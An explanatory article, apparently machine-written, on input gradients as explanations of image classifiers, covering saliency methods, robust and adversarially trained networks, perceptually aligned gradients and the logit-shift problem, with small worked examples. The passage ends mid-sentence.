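# Input gradients as explanations of image classifiers: when they look like the class, what that shows, and how architecture changes them

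## What an input gradient is and how it becomes a picture

An input gradient measures how strongly an image classifier's score for one class responds to small changes in each pixel of an image. It has one number for every pixel and colour channel, so it has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as a picture. Researchers have made such pictures for deep networks since 2013, mostly hoping to see which parts of an image a decision depends on. In many networks the gradient looks like noise, but in some it shows outlines or textures that a person would associate with the class. A readable gradient is not enough to show that a network has learned better features than one with a noisy gradient, because that conclusion also depends on what the picture shows and how it came about.

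### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one number for each class it covers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, amounts to 150,528 input numbers. A classifier for the standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, returns 1,000 scores. These raw scores are the logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

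Pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

where Sₖ is the logit of class k. The input gradient is the derivative of one score with respect to every pixel value, and from here on that score is a logit unless the text names another.

The gradient depends on which score we differentiate. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because a class's probability can rise when only the logits of the other classes have fallen. The gradient of log Pₖ equals ∇Sₖ − Σⱼ Pⱼ∇Sⱼ, so it mixes in the gradients of all the competing classes. The gradient of the loss, which training minimizes, mixes them in the same way, since the usual loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Some of the best-known gradient pictures show loss gradients, which are not strictly comparable with logit gradients. Recent work mostly still uses logits. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency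 Maps* (2026), for example, defines the plain gradient as the derivative of the predicted class's logit.

### A gradient worked out by hand

Many of the networks in this literature alternate weighted sums with a simple unit called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network with two pixels and two such units is enough to show how the gradient behaves:

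h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), S = 2h₁ + h₂

For the image (0.6, 0.3), the first unit receives 0.3 and is on, and the second receives −0.1 and is off, so the logit is 0.6. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients used to update weights during training, finds the input gradient by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. It starts with 1 at the logit and multiplies by the weight on each connection, which sends 2 back to h₁ and 1 back to h₂. Each ReLU passes its number on unchanged if the unit was on and replaces it with zero if the unit was off, so only the 2 remains. Multiplying it by the first unit's pixel weights, (1, −1), gives the gradient (2, −2).

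If we now brighten the second pixel so that the image becomes (0.6, 0.5), both units receive 0.1 and are on. The logit is 0.3, and the gradient is 2·(1, −1) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, −1). As the pixel brightens, the gradient stays at (2, −2) until the two pixels sum to 1, then jumps to (3, −1) because h₂ switches on.

A full-sized ReLU network behaves the same way. It is linear within each small region of pixel space, and its gradient changes abruptly at the borders between regions. Simonyan and colleagues set out the backward rules for other common layers. A convolution, which slides one small grid of weights across the image, sends the signal back through the same grid, flipped. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, sends the whole signal back to the position that held that value.

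### Why anyone expects the picture to be readable

The expectation comes from linear models. If S(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w at every image, and the size of each weight directly measures how much its pixel can matter. Simonyan and colleagues carried this over to deep networks with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the network near an image x₀ with the linear function that has the same value and slope there:

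S(x) ≈ S(x₀) + ∇S(x₀)·(x − x₀)

In a linear approximation of the network, the gradient serves as the weights. But a linear model has one set of weights for all images, while a deep network has a different set for each region of pixel space, and the approximation is not guaranteed to hold for changes large enough to see.

Their saliency map takes the absolute value of the gradient and keeps the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel:

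M(i, j) = max over channels of |∂S/∂x(i, j, channel)|

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass. To check that the maps carried information about objects, Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw bounding boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. With five guesses allowed per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from more than image labels. Their result is respectable for a network trained only on class labels. The boxes relied on a colour segmentation step as well as the raw gradient. This step spread outwards from the most salient 5% of pixels to cover the rest of the object.

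The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". A large gradient means only that a tiny change to that pixel would move the score more than the same change to a pixel with a smaller gradient. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) explicitly states the further assumption that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction. This assumption does not follow from the definition of the gradient, so only experiments can show whether it holds.

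Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the same gradient can look very different depending on how it is displayed. One choice is whether to keep the sign. A white ball on a dark background may produce positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, so the absolute value tends to give a clearer picture for photographs. Handwritten digits are always white on black, so their signs carry useful information. Another choice is how to treat outliers. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and the map may come out almost black unless the software caps them. Smilkov and colleagues suggest capping values at the 99th percentile.

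### The standard methods built on the gradient

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to measure a pixel's contribution instead of its sensitivity. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) in effect describes the negative of this product as a Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the pixel went to zero. The estimate is poor in the worked example. At (0.6, 0.5) the products are 1.8 and −0.5, which predicts that blacking out the first pixel lowers the logit by 1.8 and blacking out the second raises it by 0.5. The true changes are a fall of 0.3 and a rise of 0.9, because each edit flips a unit. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a sharp edge in the image can also produce a sharp edge in the product even if the gradient has none, and that a pixel with the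 value zero always has a product of zero, so a black ball doesn't show up in the map.

SmoothGrad, the method Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

(1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

SmoothGrad starts from the suspicion that much of the grain in a gradient map comes from meaningless fluctuations between neighbouring points in input space. The paper follows the derivatives at a single pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person, and finds that the values swing widely. The gradient in our example jumps in the same way, from (2, −2) to (3, −1), but only once, while a photograph's gradient jumps many times. Adding a little noise at (0.6, 0.4), which is on the border, puts about half the noisy copies on each side, so their gradients average roughly (2.5,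 −1.5). For photographs, SmoothGrad recommends noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and reports little gain beyond 50 copies. The paper judges the maps by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with.

Integrated Gradients addresses a different problem, saturation. A feature may matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, because the score has already levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient assigns x no importance at all. Their remedy is to choose a baseline image x′, usually black, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

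(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the saturated function this gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general the attributions sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In the two-pixel network, with a black baseline, the pixels of the image (0.6, 0.5) get attributions of about 1.25 and −0.95, which sum to the logit of 0.3. The drawback is that the attributions depend on the baseline, since any pixel that matches it gets zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, places gradient times input in the same family because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline reduces to it if one samples the path only at the image itself.

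Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, leaves the network alone and alters the backward pass. At every ReLU that receives a backward signal g, it passes on

g if the unit was on and g > 0, and zero otherwise

Guided backpropagation aims to produce a cleaner picture by blocking signals from units that would lower the score. Suppose h₂ in the example had an output weight of −1 instead of 1. The gradient at (0.6, 0.5) would be (1, −3), but guided backpropagation would discard the negative signal from h₂ and return (2, −2). Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is not a true gradient.

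Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that differ between classes, having found that pixel-level pictures from guided backpropagation looked nearly the same for "cat" and "dog". They took the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps Aₖ record where in the image each learned pattern occurs, and computed

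L = ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ), where aₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks originally used, which software then enlarges to cover the image. It can show that a region matters, but not which edges or textures within that region matter.

Most of these methods are still standard baselines. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) compares a new technique with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of Grad-CAM. In that comparison, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM need one backward pass per image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad need fifty. Several of the refinements fail basic checks that the plain gradient passes, even though their output is cleaner.

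### From one gradient to repeated ascent

A single gradient describes the network at one image. Gradient ascent uses a series of gradients to produce a new image rather than a map of the original. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and repeats. Simonyan and colleagues used this method to visualise what a network had learned about a class. They started from a blank image and searched for the image x that maximises S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S(x) is the class score and the second term keeps pixel values from growing without limit.

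Later work replaced that penalty with a fixed distance from a starting image. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, looked for

the x′ that minimises the loss for class y, subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

by taking gradient steps and, whenever the image strayed outside the limit, moving it back to the nearest permitted point. For image generation they drew x₀ at random from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, so the starting point already had something of the class's typical colours and layout.

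Ascent and the single gradient can give different impressions of the same network, because ascent adds up gradients from many regions of pixel space and depends on where it starts. In the two-pixel network, ascent from (0.6, 0.3) follows (2, −2) at every step. Each step raises one pixel by as much as it lowers the other, so their sum never reaches 1 and h₂ stays off. Ascent from (0.6, 0.5) by the same rule follows (3, −1) and keeps both units on.

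### Robust classifiers and adversarial training

Ascent also has a hostile use. With ordinary classifiers, someone can follow the loss gradient for a short distance and obtain an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but receives the wrong label. A robust classifier is one whose output changes little under small changes to the input. The most common way to get one is adversarial training, for which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation:

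min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, E is the average over training images x with labels y, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the unaltered images. Adversarial training first tackles the inner problem, which looks for the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most, usually by taking several steps of gradient ascent while keeping the change within Δ. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

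Other ways to make a classifier robust include training on noisy images and penalising large gradients directly. Randomised smoothing keeps the trained network but replaces its output with an average over noisy copies of the input, f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)]. This is closely related to SmoothGrad. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that, under mild conditions and provided the average keeps the gradients' signs, a SmoothGrad map is the exact gradient of the noise-smoothed model. Strictly speaking, the map therefore describes the smoothed function, not the network that produced the prediction.

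### Three meanings of "perceptually aligned"

The idea of perceptual alignment arose in work on robust classifiers, and the term now covers three separate observations. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguished them in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* before grouping them under one name.

In the earliest sense of the term, a perceptually aligned gradient is a single gradient that highlights relevant pixels. This sense goes back to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), where the loss gradients of adversarially trained networks lined up with edges and other features that people notice. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) uses the term in the same way.

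Class generation changes an image over many gradient steps, rather than displaying a single gradient. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, call gradients aligned if repeated ascent towards a class produces an image that resembles the class. Ordinary networks produce grain instead. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the paper's examples moved up to 40 units from the original. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 40 means a typical change of about 0.1 in every value. Over that distance, an image can gain feathers even if no single gradient along the way looks like a bird.

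SmoothGrad maps also look cleaner than raw gradients. Srinivas and colleagues count this as part of the same phenomenon, since the maps are gradients of a smoothed and hence more robust function. Grouping the observations this way is reasonable when looking for a common cause but risky when weighing evidence, because demonstrating one property does not establish the others, and averaging away noise after training does not change what the network has learned.

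### Looking right and being right

All three observations rest on a comparison with human perception. An explanation's faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects what the network computes, is a separate property. For example, a classifier may recognise cows partly by the grass around them. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the grass, which most viewers would take for a mistake. A map that neatly outlined the cow would look right to them but mislead them about what the classifier uses. Likewise, as Smilkov and colleagues conceded, nobody can tell by looking whether the grain in ordinary gradients is an artefact or accurately reflects how the network classifies.

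Agreement with boxes people have drawn around objects also does not establish that a map marks what the classifier used. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the example of a classifier that identifies a car partly from the road. A map that correctly marked the road would lose points for falling outside the box around the car. They proposed two scores that do not use human judgement.

The deletion score is computed by replacing an image's pixels with a constant value in batches, starting with those the map ranks highest, and recording the class probability after each batch until no original pixels remain. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map ranks the most important pixels first, the probability drops early and the area is small. The insertion score instead starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the highest-ranked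 pixels first until the image is complete, so a larger area is better. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, Petsiuk and colleagues reported deletion and insertion scores of 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, compared with 0.108 and 0.727 for their own method.

Both scores measure something real about the network, but they also depend on how the image is edited and on the shape of the map. A half-deleted photograph resembles nothing in the training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the evidence has gone. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this objection a year earlier against a similar test. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that edits can also add evidence, since an oval patch restored to a plain background may be mistaken for a balloon, and they chose blur for insertion partly for that reason. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores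 vary widely with the value that fills the gaps, while insertion favours maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply concentrated maps scored better on deletion and spread-out maps scored better on insertion. As these effects would suggest, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the two scores, along with related ones, ranked the same methods differently.

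Deletion scores are also harder to interpret for input gradients, because a gradient describes the effect of infinitesimal changes exactly, while deletion makes large changes. In the two-pixel network at (0.6, 0.5), the first pixel has three times the gradient of the second, yet blacking out the second moves the logit three times as far as blacking out the first. Both figures are correct, so a poor deletion score may mean only that a local measurement was tested with a large change, and a good score does not make the picture a full account of the decision. Papers that report several measures, such as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), treat position and faithfulness as separate results, because a map can highlight the object while the network relies on its surroundings.

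## How gradients look in ordinary and in robust classifiers

Readable gradients first drew attention between 2017 and 2019, when several groups trained classifiers to resist adversarial examples. As a side effect, the gradients of these classifiers showed edges, textures or whole objects, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Nearly all of these observations come from convolutional networks and a few datasets, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet.

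### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that noisy gradients and vulnerability to attack had a common source. They added the squared size of the loss gradient to the training loss:

L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The penalty, which dates from 1992, discourages a network from reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Ross and Doshi-Velez applied it to small networks with two convolutional layers, trained on MNIST, SVHN and a set of printed letters. Their maps show how each pixel affects the network's overall certainty, not a single logit. The maps from penalised networks were smoother and made more intuitive sense, while those from networks trained on one-step attacks looked only slightly better than those from ordinary networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez concede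 that they "cannot make any quantitative claims" about this difference.

The paper does report a pilot study in which 11 people looked at images that an attack had altered until a network misclassified them, and named the digits they found most plausible. On MNIST, they chose the attack's target for 16.4% of the images made with a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On SVHN, the gap was smaller, 46.3% against 40.0%. A looser count, which also accepted second choices and unrecognisable images as reasonable mistakes, favoured the penalised networks on both datasets, but with p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The study is suggestive at best, and tested altered images rather than gradient maps.

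A year later, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* showed a much more striking contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. It compared their loss gradients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. The gradients of ordinary networks had no visible pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the objects. The gradients were only scaled and clipped, and an appendix repeats the comparison on ten randomly chosen images, so the contrast is probably not due to careful selection. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 86.5%, but raised accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 57.8%.

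It's unclear why adversarial training helped so much more here than in the earlier paper. The two papers used different attacks and networks and displayed the gradients of different scores, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which of these differences mattered.

In one simple case, the cleaner picture reflects a change in what the classifier uses. The same paper describes a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The gradient of a linear classifier is just its weights. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label. Adversarial training kept weight only on the strongly correlated pixels, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7. We can't read a deep network's features from its gradient in this way, and the paper calls its gradient experiments "only exploratory".

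### Generating images with one classifier

The differences are larger under gradient ascent. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* also followed the loss gradient from photographs in Restricted ImageNet to a distance of 40, although the robust networks had been trained only against changes of length 1 or less. The resulting images often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, and like noisy copies of the original when it was ordinary.

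Santurkar and colleagues used this to generate images. They trained a standard ResNet-50 adversarially on each dataset and took 60 gradient steps from a random, blurry starting image. Their published samples, drawn at random, contain recognisable animals and objects. The same procedure filled in missing patches and turned crude sketches into something like photographs. The ImageNet classifier they used was only 45% accurate, so a network can have impressive gradients and still classify rather poorly.

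Two standard measures of sample quality gave opposite rankings. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The robust classifier scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and a lower value is better. BigGAN did much better on FID, with 7.4 against 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one used to compute the Inception Score. The FID result is therefore more informative.

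Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras and used them to edit images of one animal into the other. This worked with a classifier trained to resist changes of limited total length. A classifier trained to resist changes of limited size per pixel did not produce plausible horses and seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Robustness had not prevented the network from learning a shortcut, although in this case the generated images helped to reveal it.

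### Randomised smoothing

All of these generated images came from adversarially trained networks, so they might have reflected some peculiarity of that training. Kaur and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust without training it on attacks. They took a network trained on images with added random noise and averaged its outputs over noisy copies of each input, as described earlier. A small adversarial change has little effect on the average because the noise is much larger.

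Smoothing also comes with a proof. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest average probabilities, the predicted class cannot change for any alteration of the image shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is about 0.64. The noise itself typically has a length of about 194 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In practice the averages are estimates from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. With this technique, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reached a provable accuracy of 49% on ImageNet against all changes shorter than about 0.5. No comparable proof was available for large adversarially trained networks.

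Kaur and colleagues used a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and took 300 steps towards a target class, averaging the logit gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. The images resembled the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, but often lacked overall coherence. One attempt at a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. More noise made the images more coherent. At σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce a single object, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features across the image. Adding adversarial training to the base network made little visible difference.

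This result shows that alignment is not peculiar to adversarial training. Experiments with the gradient penalty had already suggested this on small images, and smoothing, a very different technique, confirmed it on ImageNet. It is still unclear which part of smoothing is responsible, because the smoothed classifier differs from the ordinary one both in its training on noisy images and in the averaging of its gradients. Images made with one noisy copy per step looked only slightly less developed than those made with 20. This suggests that the training is responsible, but using different noise at each of 300 steps also averages out much of the noise. Kaur and colleagues left the cause open, and researchers have since proposed several theories to explain the link between alignment and robustness.

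### Putting a number on the match

Researchers made most of these judgements by eye. Ganz and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that alignment was a qualitative trait without an established measure, and that there are countless ways to make an image look more like a given class. So there is no single correct gradient to compare with.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, had proposed a narrower measure, the match between the gradient and the image itself:

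α(x) = |x · ∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖

Here S is the logit of the predicted class. The numerator is the absolute value of the sum of gradient times input over all pixels, and the denominator removes the effect of the gradient's length. For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, α(x) equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier must have a better match.

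The constant terms in a real network break this equality. Suppose the two-pixel network from the previous section classifies by whether its logit is above zero. At (0.6, 0.3) the gradient is (2, −2), and both the alignment and the distance to the boundary are 0.21. At (0.6, 0.5) the second unit, which contains a constant of −1, is also on. The alignment rises to 0.41, but the boundary is only 0.1 away.

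Etmann and colleagues tested the relationship in deep networks by training 16 small networks on MNIST and fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the model's median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. Across individual images within one model, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A more robust ImageNet model therefore tends to have better-aligned gradients overall, but good alignment on one photograph is weak evidence of the model's robustness on that photograph.

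The measure is also only a rough proxy for what people see. It depends on how the image encodes colour, and its numerator leaves out black pixels, as gradient times input does. More fundamentally, it compares the gradient with the whole image, including the background, rather than with the class.

Srinivas and colleagues later compared gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which images become more probable. They used LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's features. Under three kinds of robust training, similarity rose gradually with robustness. On small ImageNet images, however, excessively robust models were less accurate, and their gradients were less similar to the estimate.

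### How little robustness is enough

At the other end of the scale, alignment appears with surprisingly little robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes. Even the smallest, which could alter each pixel value by just 1/255, gave gradients that visibly matched the image. The accuracies were as follows:

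| Largest change in training | Unaltered images | Attacks of 4/255 | Attacks of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained at 1/255 is as accurate as the ordinary one. It has almost no robustness to the larger attack, though it withstands about a third of the attacks at 4/255. The result shows that aligned gradients don't require strong robustness or a large loss of accuracy, but not that they can arise without any robustness.

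Aggarwal and colleagues also tested whether adversarially trained networks are better at locating objects when trained only on image labels. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, they counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. Given the true class, an ordinary ResNet-50 placed 60.4% of its boxes correctly, and the version with the weakest adversarial training placed 77.9%. When the predicted class also had to be right, the figures were 50.0% and 61.0%, the latter close to the 62.3% of a specialised method. Stronger adversarial training reduced the advantage, and at the strongest setting the score on this stricter measure was 50.1%, about the same as the ordinary network's.

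Light adversarial training also improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. A network trained on SVHN classified 54.0% of MNIST digits correctly after ordinary training and 76.0% after adversarial training at 1/255. But training with random noise of matching strength gave 74.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on attacks.

None of this establishes that the aligned gradients caused the improvements. Adversarial training changes a network's weights, sensitivity and gradients together, so the aligned gradients may be a by-product of whatever improved the results on birds and digits. The link between alignment and robustness has the same problem, because these studies never varied one while holding the other fixed. Later experiments that train for alignment directly come closer to a causal test.

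More recent work also finds that training against small attacks is enough to change how gradients look. *MAGIC* (2022) generated images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against only small changes so that it kept its high accuracy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compared ResNet-50 gradients on ImageNet across a range of attack sizes. As the attacks shrank, the gradient maps approached a sparse map with few strong pixels rather than the noisy map that ordinary training produces.

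### Robust networks as tools

Researchers now use these observations without having settled what causes them. One use is in diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise and can follow a classifier's gradient towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the usual classifier with an adversarially trained one and reported better images from the same random starting points. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier adversarially for this reason.

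*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust network to explain an ordinary one. A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer, for example "dog" instead of "cat". Following an ordinary classifier's gradient alone tends to produce an adversarial example instead.

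Their method instead looks for a path of realistic images. An image generator g turns each point zᵢ on the path into a picture, and a robust ResNet-50 measures how much neighbouring pictures differ. Up to a constant, the cost of the path is

E = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²

where hₖ is the output of the robust network's k-th chosen layer and wₖ adjusts for the layer's size. The first stage fixes the original image at one end and an example of the target class at the other, then minimises E to find a geodesic, meaning a locally shortest path under this measure of distance. The second stage releases the far end and pulls it towards the original, while a loss term from the ordinary classifier keeps the new answer in place.

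Zaher and colleagues tested this on animal faces, human faces and plant leaves. When they measured distance with an ordinary ResNet-50, the intermediate images faded or jumped between classes, whereas the robust network gave smoother transitions. On the animal faces, their counterfactuals had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods, and an LPIPS distance from the original of 0.24, compared with 0.59. The counterfactuals changed the classifier's answer 95% of the time, within the range of the other methods. Some of the largest advantages were on measures that use robust features. These measures favour a method built on such features, even though the evaluation used a separate robust network.

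Much of the realism of these images comes from the generator and the robust network, which are not part of the classifier under study. A convincing dog at the end of the path shows that the ordinary classifier labels that image as a dog, but not that it recognises dogs by the features a person would notice.

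## Theories of why some gradients look like the class

Two classifiers can give every image the same probabilities and still have completely different logit gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) proved in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. How well a network classifies therefore can't fully explain why its gradients look like the class. They proposed that this happens when the network's logits happen to describe which images are probable. Later researchers studied the gradient's direction, asking whether it points towards other realistic images or away from all of them.

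### Changing the gradient without changing the classifier

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, the factor exp(g(x)) appears above and below the line and cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same function g of the input to the logit fᵢ of every class i leaves every probability, prediction and loss the same, but changes each logit gradient from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g.

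Suppose a classifier of three-pixel images has two classes with the logits f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂. The gradient of f₁ is (1, 0, 0), so a map for class 1 marks the first pixel. Adding g = 10x₃ to both logits changes this gradient to (1, 0, 10). The third pixel now dominates the map, although it has no influence on the decision. For the image (1, 0, 0.5), the probability of class 1 is 0.73 before and after the change. Since g can be any differentiable function, we could also choose one that adds a picture of a cat to the gradient of every class.

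The proof shows that logit gradients can be arbitrary, but ordinary training does little to create a large common term shared by all the logits. The derivatives of the softmax loss with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the last layer's weights across classes. Weight decay, a widely used penalty on large weights, shrinks that average. The logit gradients of real networks are therefore probably less arbitrary than the proof allows.

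Grad-CAM has the same weakness when it starts from logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a network in this way and found that heatmaps meant to locate a soccer ball changed when computed from logits but not when computed from probabilities.

### Gradients that the shift leaves alone

The common term cancels in the difference between two logits. In the example, f₁ − f₂ has the gradient (1, −1, 0) with or without g. The loss gradient doesn't change either, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, which g doesn't change. For class 1 at (1, 0, 0.5), the loss gradient is about (−0.27, 0.27, 0). The shift therefore doesn't affect the early finding that adversarially trained networks have readable loss gradients. Kaur and colleagues and Etmann and colleagues worked with logits, which a common term could in principle alter.

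With more than two classes, we have to decide how much of each competing logit to subtract. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, weighted the competitors by their probabilities:

∇fₜ − Σₛ αₛ∇fₛ, with αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ)

where t is the target class and the sum covers all the others. Multiplying this by pₜ(1 − pₜ) gives the gradient of the target's probability. The two have the same direction, so in practice one can simply differentiate the probability.

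Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. On nine ImageNet networks, they changed each pixel value by at most 0.003 according to the sign of the gradient. Following the plain logit gradient raised the logit, whereas following the weighted difference raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy. They also tested Grad-CAM on bird photographs for which the network gave two species a substantial probability. On average, the runner-up had 0.288 of the top two species' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence against the runner-up, which should have lowered its share. With ordinary Grad-CAM the share rose to 0.402, and with the weighted version it fell to 0.199. A map for a single logit evidently contains much that several classes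 have in common.

Contrastive maps are still used. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, and computes the class probabilities directly from the differences between maps.

Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledged that two networks with almost identical losses can have very different loss gradients. For example, suppose we add a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss along each pixel, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. The ripple from one pixel changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change that pixel's derivative by up to 10. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, removes a ripple this fine but not a common term such as 10x₃. Srinivas and Fleuret also pointed out that the loss gradient is close to zero for a confident prediction,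 so small random effects of training can easily outweigh it.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites the shift result as a reason to guide image generation with an adversarially trained classifier. The result supports that choice only weakly, because adversarial training uses the same softmax loss as ordinary training and so leaves the common term equally unconstrained.

### Logits as a model of images

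To explain why logit gradients are readable at all, Srinivas and Fleuret read the softmax backwards. Suppose that exp(fᵢ(x))/Z is the probability density of drawing the image x together with the class i, where the constant Z makes the total equal to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of class i for a known image:

p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

This is the softmax, so we can read any softmax classifier as containing a model of images that nobody trained it to have. (Joint energy-based models train it on purpose.) If all classes are equally common, then

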